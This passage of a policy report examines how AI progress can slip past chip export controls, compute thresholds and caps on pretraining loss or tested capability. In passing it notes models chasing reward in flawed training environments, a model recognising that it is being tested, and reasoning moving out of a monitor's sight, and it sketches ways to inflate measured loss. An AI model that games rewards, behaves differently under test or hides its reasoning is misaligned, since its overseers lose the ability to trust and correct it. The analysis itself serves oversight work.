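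The dispute is partly about whether distillation is wrong. It is legal and common, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) points out that American developers also build products on Chinese models. But Chinese companies chose to publish those models, so the example does not answer the American complaint about breaking terms of use.

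People with inside knowledge also disagree about how much distillation helped. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has a reason to favor its account, since the official's government wants tighter restrictions and the developers want credit for their own work.

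Recent events at Z.AI partly support each view. According to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the company planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), in November 2026 but missed the date partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. That same month, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. Z.AI says a new design lets it match models about three or four times as large. Distillation seems to have mattered a good deal for at least one flagship model, but Chinese developers also have other ways to save computing power.

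Some of this distillation would have happened without chip controls, because it is a cheap way to improve a model anywhere. Reuters found that China was using it partly to offset the chip restrictions, but Reuters' documents cannot show how much of it was for that purpose.

### How long the gaps stayed open

Times in the table run from the date the relevant rule took effect, or from October 2022 for gaps that already existed when the chip controls began.

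| What the rule specified | Uncovered channel | Action against it | Months open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link speed and performance score | A800 and H800 | November 2023 | 13 |
| Shipment to China | Foreign subsidiaries | November 2023 | 13 |
| Performance score and density | H20 | April 2025; reversed in July | 17 |
| Names on a blacklist | Unlisted affiliates | September 2025; suspended after six weeks | 36 |
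| Export of the chip | Rented chips abroad | November 2026 | 49 |
| Hardware only | Distillation | Companies' own safeguards | Still open in law |

The first of these gaps is a better example of haste than any of the four agreements in the previous section. The Bureau of Industry and Security consulted its technical advisers in 2022 but did not ask for public comments until it had issued the rule. It received 43 responses, and some companies told it that longer consultation would have prevented unintended effects. In its reply, published in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau accepted that consultation helps. It had expected some unintended effects, and had issued the 2022 rule in interim form so that it could correct them.

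The bureau argued that delaying the rule to give six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers acquire chipmaking tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers. That would have been displacement in time, with purchases moving to the months before the rule. CSIS reports significant stockpiling in China even without such notice. A rule issued quickly may therefore deny more computing power than a careful rule announced in advance, even if the quick rule has a flaw that takes 13 months to fix.

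Doubts about the bureau's legal powers help explain the longest gap, which concerned remote access. Haste does not explain it, because American officials knew about remote access by October 2023 at the latest, when they wrote the headquarters rule partly to stop Chinese companies from setting up their own cloud servers abroad. Other companies could still rent computing power to Chinese ones. The Basel Committee had a similar problem, since it could not write rules for lenders that its members did not supervise.

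### How much computing power leaked

The leakage rate for a single chip follows from its specifications. If a Chinese company bought 1,000 A800s instead of 1,000 A100s, leakage in raw arithmetic was 100 percent, although the slower links between chips would have wasted some of that speed in a large training run. If it bought 1,000 H20s instead of 1,000 H100s, leakage was 15 percent, and it would have needed about 6,700 H20s to match the H100s' arithmetic.

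Leakage was higher for running finished models than for training them. A chip generating text spends much of its time reading the model's parameters from memory. The 2023 thresholds did not cover memory speed, and the H20 reads memory slightly faster than the H100, so for some uses it was nearly as good as the chip it replaced.

A total for all the channels is much harder to calculate, because it would require knowing how many chips Chinese companies bought, rented and smuggled, and estimating what they would have bought without the controls. Smugglers hide their sales, and cloud companies have little reason to publish their customers' usage.

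Moonshot's plans give a rough idea of how much one company depended on rented chips. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and expects that to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people cited by The Business Times. If the time between releases depended only on computing power, a doubling would mean that overseas data centers supplied half of Moonshot's total. The true share would be higher, because some of the work in those six months must take the same time however many chips Moonshot has. Moonshot could also respond by training smaller models, and one company may not be typical.

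Distillation does not fit into this calculation, because it transfers abilities rather than computing power. Suppose a Chinese developer trains its model on ten billion tokens of answers from an American model that performs 400 billion operations per token. Producing those answers would take 4 × 10^21 operations, or 1/25,000 of a training run of 10^26 operations. Counting operations would make distillation look trivial, even if the answers saved the developer months of work.

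### Did the controls work anyway?

Critics of the controls can point out that, after years of restrictions, Chinese companies were still building models that challenged those of American rivals, and spending much less. The shortage of chips may also have encouraged them to use chips more efficiently and develop domestic suppliers, a pressure that CSET predicted in 2023. If those gains last, the controls will have strengthened the industry they were meant to hold back.

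Supporters of the controls can point to their effects after the United States closed more of the gaps. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that the November 2026 rule and the safeguards against distillation hit methods Chinese developers had long relied on. The new rule could push Z.AI's delayed flagship into 2027, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months.

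The two arguments are more compatible than they sound. If losing overseas chips would halve Moonshot's pace, the earlier controls left Chinese developers with a great deal of computing power that they can't easily replace. The controls probably slowed them from 2022 to 2026, but by much less than the rules on direct sales would suggest. A lag in releases also doesn't show whether the controls achieved their original purpose of limiting China's military uses of AI, because a model that arrives nine months late may still be good enough for many of those uses.

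Most of the evidence of a larger slowdown comes from forecasts by unnamed sources, made within days of the new rule. Chinese developers could still find new ways to get access to chips, and those that rent chips abroad may keep much of their access until the February 2027 deadline.

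## How could AI development move around a limit on training compute?

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. Developers can build a more capable model without crossing the threshold if they use better algorithms, train on a stronger model's outputs, build on an existing model, or use more compute when the model runs. Better algorithms matter most, because every year they lower the compute a given ability requires, whether or not anyone wants to avoid a rule.

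### The thresholds in law and in proposals

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 | What crossing it triggers | Compute it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force | Notice to the European Commission, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | All work meant to improve the model before deployment |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force | A public report on each model; a safety framework from large companies | The original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |
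| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Similar to California's |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025) | 10^24 | Proposal | A ban on the training run | The training run, with a lower limit of 10^23 for later training |

The three laws let developers train models of any size. The EU presumes that a model above the compute threshold could pose systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate models below it. California's duties are lighter. The National Law Review explains that a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A California State Assembly analysis notes that the bill set no particular standards for these documents. Developers only have to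 explain whether and how they manage the risks.

New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. Some states have considered other tests for which companies to cover. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

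The draft treaty is much stricter. As Barnett (2026) describes it in *The Closing Window*, states would ban training above the threshold, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, track the production of new chips, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. People could keep using existing models.

### How developers count operations

Developers can estimate training compute in two ways. One starts from the model, and the other from the hardware:

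training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

training compute ≈ number of chips × seconds of use × top speed × share of top speed achieved

Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is almost four times the EU threshold but well under half of California's.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) found that the two estimates differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose that developers report both and use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If one method gives 8 × 10^24 and the other 1.12 × 10^25, the geometric mean is about 9.5 × 10^24, which puts the model just under the EU line.

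A harder problem is deciding which computation to count. Erben and colleagues would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it produces training material that depends on the model's current state. They would leave out everything else, such as the compute used to make a dataset that other developers could reuse. Their framework is non-binding advice to the Commission.

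The second condition can make a large difference. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that taught itself the board game Go, searched through possible continuations before each practice move and then learned from the result. The search took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations per move and the learning step about 10^11. Counting only the learning steps would leave out more than 99 percent of the operations.

### More efficient algorithms

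Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less training compute, for example through better data or model designs. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many different tests of AI models on a single scale so that they could compare models released years apart. They estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At a constant rate of improvement:

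compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ (yearly gain)^t

An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The compute needed would fall below California's threshold almost at once and below the EU's after about 15 months.

Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. Barnett gives a range from threefold to sixtyfold, which leads to very different forecasts for an ability that starts at 10^26 FLOP:

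| Yearly gain | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until 10^24 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.6 years |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 1.1 years |

Even at the slowest rate, a ban at 10^24 FLOP would block today's most advanced abilities for only about four years, so the draft treaty also restricts research. None of the rules in the first table counts efficiency gains, and counting operations more carefully would not capture them, because the operations they save never take place.

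A cap would still slow progress. Erben and colleagues report that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency sixfold, the combined gain is 27-fold a year. With compute held fixed, only the sixfold efficiency gain would remain, which is 54 percent of the earlier pace on a logarithmic scale. The slowdown would be larger if researchers need big experiments to discover better algorithms.

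On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026). Outside estimates had typically been too high. According to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. Most of the year's Claude models were therefore below California's threshold.

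The post called this "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring large groups of chips. One commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covers most but not all Claude models, and that the largest may well have passed 10^26 FLOP. Nesov guessed that one of the largest, Claude Fable 5.0, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, a developer would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match it. Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

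### Distillation and synthetic data

In an essay, Epoch AI, a research group, and members of Google DeepMind's policy team described how much training compute distillation can save. An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the abilities of its "teacher", the stronger model it learned from, and used 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. Meta later used its largest Llama 4 model to help train the smaller ones.

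Three amounts of compute go into a distilled model, or "student": the teacher's training, the teacher's work in producing material for the student, and the student's own training. According to Epoch AI, current policies usually count only the last. Suppose a student with 50 billion parameters learns from 10 trillion tokens, and a teacher with 500 billion parameters supplies its predictions for each token. A model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, and about six when it also learns from the token:

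student's training = 6 × (50 billion) × (10 trillion) = 3 × 10^24 FLOP

teacher's predictions = 2 × (500 billion) × (10 trillion) = 10^25 FLOP

If only the student's compute counts, the model is well below the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues would also count the compute used for the teacher's predictions, which brings the total to 1.3 × 10^25, above the threshold. Under their two conditions, the teacher's own training would still not count.

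The teacher can also write ordinary text for the student to study, a kind of synthetic data. Epoch AI says the EU AI Act counts the compute used to generate such data and that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, did not. Erben and colleagues would mostly leave this compute out, because another developer could reuse the text. Leaving it out simplifies the count but gives developers a reason to use text instead of the teacher's direct predictions.

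A limit that doesn't count the compute used to generate training data usually misses a small share of the operations. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating the synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. Answers that a developer takes from a rival's model, as Chinese companies did under the chip controls, add far less.

A rule can instead cover distilled models explicitly. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. To enforce such a rule, a regulator has to find out where a model's training data came from, which is difficult when the developer distilled another company's model in breach of that company's terms of use.

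Current rules also don't count the compute used to build reward models, according to Epoch AI. These separate models score the main model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Building a good one can take millions of sample answers, and its quality strongly affects what the main model learns.

### Reusing and fine-tuning existing models

A developer can also train a finished model further, and a small amount of extra training sometimes brings large gains. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which was probably the same model with extra training in reasoning and more compute at the time of use. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions and from 50 to 95 percent on hard mathematics problems. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o.

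DeepSeek R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent after reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as its pretraining. These gains depended on a strong starting model and were largest in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

Under California's law, a model's compute total already includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, according to definitions published by the California Department of Technology. A developer therefore cannot escape the count by splitting one long training process into several short ones.

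A gap may remain when two companies share the work. The law applies to a "frontier developer", defined as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on a model to pass the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes it, and another trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds the threshold, but neither company has passed it alone, so on a literal reading neither has to publish a report. A court or regulator might read the definition more broadly.

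The EU has a similar boundary. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The kind of reasoning training used for o1-high would have fallen well below that threshold.

Counting every operation would not fully solve the problem, because some operations add more to a model's capability than others. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP that gets another 8 percent in reasoning training reaches 9.7 × 10^25, still under California's threshold, but it may have gained more than it would from doubling its pretraining. This weakness could shrink as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. At close to that pace,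 it would soon become a large part of the total.

### Inference compute

Compute spent when a model is used, on longer reasoning or many attempts at the same question, does not count toward the model's training total. Britain's AI Security Institute tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, with higher limits on the compute they could use. The institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limits changed how hard a task the agents could solve and how fast the frontier seemed to be moving.

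In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the EU threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary code and found that none attached any duty to inference. California's definition also lists only training. Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model makes up the difference with more computation when it is used. These figures are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

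Unlike training, inference uses compute again for every question. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP. A thousand attempts at the same question, at 10,000 tokens each, take 2 × 10^18 FLOP, or ten thousand times as much. A developer that trained with 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^26 could answer about 50 million questions this way before using up the compute it saved.

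A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would reach that number within days, so heavy inference is a poor substitute for training in a mass-market product. Heavy inference suits a user with a few very valuable questions, such as a company designing its next model or a government looking for software flaws. These uses are among those that worry regulators most.

The draft treaty would permit inference on existing models because its supporters consider them safe enough. Barnett accepts that this could change if inference alone made these models dangerous, but notes that very heavy use might require large groups of chips, which the treaty would already monitor. Barnett also warns that inference is generally much harder to control than training. A model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train may run on a few.

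Tools raise a model's abilities in a similar way. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which connects Anthropic's models to programming tools and databases. These connections let the models do much more with the same training compute.

Developers might also split one large training run across many small sites, which would matter most under a treaty that monitors only large ones.

### Telling evasion from ordinary progress

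Most of these methods save money, so developers would use them even without a rule. Only the extra use that a threshold causes counts as displacement. For example, companies distill models mainly because smaller ones cost less to run and answer faster.

Anthropic's 2026 models probably reflect ordinary progress rather than an effort to stay under California's threshold. Crossing the threshold mainly meant publishing reports, and Anthropic already published detailed accounts of its models, so avoiding it would hardly justify redesigning a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars. Some of the company's largest models may have crossed it. The law still covers less than legislators probably expected, because a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP needs no transparency report even if it is among the best in the world.

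Evasion should leave signs that ordinary progress does not. If developers were avoiding a threshold, many models would use slightly less training compute than the threshold and few would use slightly more, much as Nvidia designed its H20 chip to score slightly under an American export limit. Developers might also choose methods that cost more overall but reduce the compute that officially counts, such as paying for huge amounts of synthetic data. Public data can't confirm whether this is happening, because most companies no longer publish their training compute.

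Developers have little reason to change their plans if crossing the compute threshold only triggers a reporting duty, but they have a strong reason if it triggers a ban. California may be moving toward heavier duties. In November 2026, the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

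Suppose a ban led developers to put more effort into efficiency, so that the yearly gain rose from sixfold to eightfold. After two years, an ability would need 1/64 of its original compute instead of 1/36. Ordinary progress would account for a factor of 36 in that reduction, and displacement for the remaining factor of about 1.8. A regulator would need to lower the threshold to account for both, but stricter enforcement could only help with displacement. A ban could also reduce the yearly gain if it ended the large experiments in which researchers discover better methods.

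### The case for a compute threshold

Supporters of thresholds mostly accept that compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using thresholds only to detect models that might be risky. Crossing a threshold would trigger a notice and then tests of the model, and the developer's obligations would depend on the results. A threshold used this way can be worthwhile even if it misses some models, because regulators don't have to test thousands of small ones.

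Compute also has practical advantages over the alternatives. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, whereas tests of ability can't be run until there is a model to test. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could notify regulators three to four weeks before a run starts. An outside auditor can later check the compute figure without seeing the model.

A large training run is also hard to hide. The table assumes that Nvidia's H100 chips work at 40 percent of their top speed for 90 days and rent for $2 an hour each:

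| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s needed | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 32,500 | $140 million |
| 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 | $23 million |
| 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 | $3.9 million |
| 10^24 | 325 | $1.4 million |

A site with 32,500 of these chips draws tens of megawatts of power, and its suppliers, landlord and electricity company all know it exists. To use such traces, Erben and colleagues propose that cloud companies identify their largest customers and that regulators keep a list of big data centers. They also propose protecting whistleblowers and investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute.

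The first three rows show the training run needed to reach the same ability today, in one year and in two years, if training efficiency improves sixfold each year. Within two years, the run shrinks from one of the larger computing projects in the world to something a mid-sized company could rent. Large runs are hard to hide, but this protects a threshold only while dangerous models remain expensive to train.

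Missing a capable model matters much more for a ban than for a filter. If a filter misses one, regulators can still learn about it in other ways and examine it later. A ban is meant to prevent the model from existing. Barnett points out that once a developer has trained a dangerous model, other countries may never be able to confirm that it has deleted every copy. The threshold for a ban therefore has to be low enough that nothing below it is dangerous, and governments have to keep lowering it as algorithms improve.

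### When a fixed line catches too many models

A threshold that stays at the same number of operations can also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford to cross it, including many whose models are far from the frontier. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI similarly concluded from its own projections that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

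Erben and colleagues thought the EU should aim to examine the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommended raising its compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They suggested the threshold could instead move automatically, for instance by staying at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run.

Kaplan's figures weaken the case for that recommendation, which came more than a year earlier. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the EU's presumption would no longer cover most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A threshold tied to the largest known run could also exclude capable models, because one very large run would raise it above smaller models that are nearly as capable. It would also rely on compute estimates, which were often too high in Anthropic's case.

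Regulators thus have reason to lower the compute threshold as algorithms improve, but also to raise it as the number of models grows. The right choice depends on whether the goal is to examine the few most advanced models or every model with a given ability, and Erben and colleagues note that the AI Act leaves this unclear.

California will soon face the same choice. Its Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definition of a frontier model. The law requires the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know early whether they are covered. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, predicts that the state's early decisions about which companies to cover will shape its management of AI risks for years.

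## Would a limit on pretraining loss or tested capability be harder to sidestep?

Either limit would be harder than a compute threshold to sidestep with better algorithms. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and capability tests measure what the finished model can do. A limit on loss does not restrict reinforcement learning or other later training. A limit on tested capability covers later training too, but only if the testers bring out what the model can do.

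### How loss works

A language model reads text token by token and gives every possible next token a probability. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, the loss depends only on the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct next token)

perplexity = e^loss

Loss is therefore also known as log-perplexity. Suppose two models see the word "Rain" and must predict the rest of the sentence "Rain is likely on Tuesday", with each word counting as one token:

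| Correct next word | Weaker model's probability | Stronger model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| is | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| likely | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| on | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Tuesday | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| **Loss** | **1.55** | **1.18** |
| **Perplexity** | **4.7** | **3.2** |

A perplexity of 4.7 means the weaker model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.7 equally likely words.

Suppose a company finds a training method that is six times as efficient. If it keeps using the same compute, the model's loss falls, and a limit on loss would eventually stop the company but a compute threshold would not. If it cuts its compute to a sixth, the loss stays about the same, so the model is as close to a limit on loss as before, even if it has dropped below a compute threshold. The same holds for a model distilled from a stronger one. Efficiency matters here because Kaplan thinks a developer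 could in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP.

### OpenAI's proposal

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the models had not seen in training. Pachocki argued that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, so loss could serve as a shared measure of general ability.

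Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a set milestone. One possible milestone was a successor to monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" once loss on OpenAI's sample fell to about 0.68 to 0.70, but did not know what they would be.

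OpenAI may reach that range soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation nonprofit METR, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November. At the recent pace, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four, compared with one and a half to two and a half years at the earlier pace.

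The speed-up may be partly an artifact. OpenAI admits that its sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code in particular. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, expresses doubt that this explains the shape of the curve. Tests on models with published weights also gave similar results whether researchers measured loss on code or on ordinary web text.

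Pachocki conceded that loss is hard to compare across companies, isn't tied to any particular danger that a company could act on, and doesn't measure progress outside pretraining. He also conceded that nobody knows how low loss can go, since no model can predict text perfectly.

David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, showed that loss per token is hard to compare between companies, because Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. In the example above, the weaker model's total loss was 6.2 over four tokens, or 1.55 per token. If another company's system split the same sentence into six tokens and its model predicted the sentence equally well, its loss would be 1.04 per token. A limit on loss per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than equally good models from OpenAI.

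OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokens was easy. The adjustment probably is easy, because dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the problem. The naval powers had a harder task in 1929, when even their own admirals disagreed about how many small guns equaled a large one. The companies would also have to agree on a sample of text, since a model does better on the kind of text it trained on. Three researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think an outside body could assemble such a sample fairly easily.

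### Equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 by publishing that company's loss figures too. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit on its own, mainly because it doesn't register reinforcement learning. To show this, Kaplan set loss beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, gives the figures:

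| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so only comparisons within a company are valid. A cap of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

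OpenAI's longer record fits this. Loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved enormously. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* likewise finds that faster gains on its index roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心's report of METR's analysis, OpenAI's loss began falling much faster in 2026, but its capability scores did not rise correspondingly faster. A given fall in loss therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in ability, so a regulator could not set a loss cap by working back from the ability it wanted to prevent.

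### Making a model's loss look worse

Kaplan also objects that a developer could raise its measured loss while giving up almost nothing. Customers never see a model's loss, so they would not mind if it got worse. A developer could change how training winds down, add other goals to next-token prediction, or not try to match the format of the test text. These changes would not necessarily weaken the model after reinforcement learning, and some could happen without any intent to cheat.

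The AI Futures Project's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to any token containing it, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

Much smaller distortions would be enough. Suppose a model gave 5 percent of its probability at every step to a nonsense token, which its developer ignored in use. Every correct token would get 95 percent of its former probability, and measured loss would rise by −ln(0.95), or 0.051. That equals about four months of progress at OpenAI's recent pace. The model would still rank real words in the same order, so its best guesses wouldn't change. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves more generally that the more accurate of two models does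 not always have the lower loss, because loss also depends on how confident each model is.

An auditor who looked at the model's outputs would catch the nonsense token at once. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors who can read the training code and data to notice most blatant tricks. They worry more about changes with an innocent explanation, such as a switch from predicting one token at a time to predicting several. Manheim thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures. Kaplan's comparison with capability scores is a persuasive counterargument, because a company that wants a low capability score has to sell a worse product or lie about its tests.

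### Would effort move to reinforcement learning?

If developers could not improve pretraining, they would presumably spend more on later stages. Kaplan expects them to apply very heavy reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper pretrained models, and perhaps to add next-token prediction to the later stage, where a cap on pretraining loss would not apply.

The best available estimate of how fast AI would keep improving under a cap on pretraining loss comes from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve...*, a study of 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. The top score among these models on Epoch AI's index rose by 13.3 points a year. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, or 52 percent of that rate (margin of error 35 to 75 percent). On the central estimate, a cap on loss would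 at most halve the pace of progress.

The 52 percent is easy to mistake for a leakage rate. It describes progress that was happening anyway, with no cap in force, so it belongs in the baseline. Leakage would be whatever the cap added to it. If a cap removed the other 6.4 points a year, and developers who shifted their effort raised the remaining pace from 6.9 to 9.3 points, then:

leakage rate = (9.3 − 6.9) ÷ 6.4 ≈ 38 percent

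Nobody has measured that shift. The baseline may also be too high for the leading American companies under a cap, because some of the models in the study probably learned from the answers of stronger closed models. This source of progress would run out if those stronger models stopped improving.

At 38 percent leakage, a cap would do net harm only if a point gained through reinforcement learning were about 2.7 times as dangerous as one gained through pretraining. Kaplan argues that gains from reinforcement learning are more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks with automatic rewards. A mistake in one environment can teach a model to chase the reward in ways its developers did not intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

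Kaplan also published misalignment scores from automated audits of four models that entered later training together. Lower scores are better:

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at recognizing that it was in a test. The comparison also varies the strength of pretraining and doesn't isolate the amount of reinforcement learning, which a cap would increase.

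OpenAI mainly worries that better pretraining makes models harder to monitor. It has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this finding but expects monitoring models to improve at the same rate. The two companies thus disagree about which channel is more harmful, and neither has published strong enough evidence to settle the question.

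Larsen and colleagues have a different worry about later training. They think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. Such a system could probably build still more capable AI despite the cap, in which case even a low leakage rate would not be very reassuring.

### Limits triggered by tests

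A limit based on tested capability avoids most of these problems. Tests of the finished model capture gains from reinforcement learning, distillation, better tools and longer reasoning, and they would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5. They can also target a specific danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes assessments in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, with and without a model's help. Several developers have promised to hold back or protect a model if it reaches capabilities they name in advance.

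These promises depend on accurate tests, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, has warned that evaluations are not on track to play the role that governments and companies expect of them. One reason is that testers often give models too little computing power. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, measured the length of the hacking tasks that the best models could complete 80 percent of the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. That length rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million.

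A rule might apply once models can handle 8-hour tasks. The best models have already passed that point when tested with the larger token budget, but would need two more doublings to reach it with the smaller one. AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at the smaller budget, so a rule that relied on that test would take effect more than nine months late, even if no one cheated. AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a fixed testing budget becomes more misleading over time.

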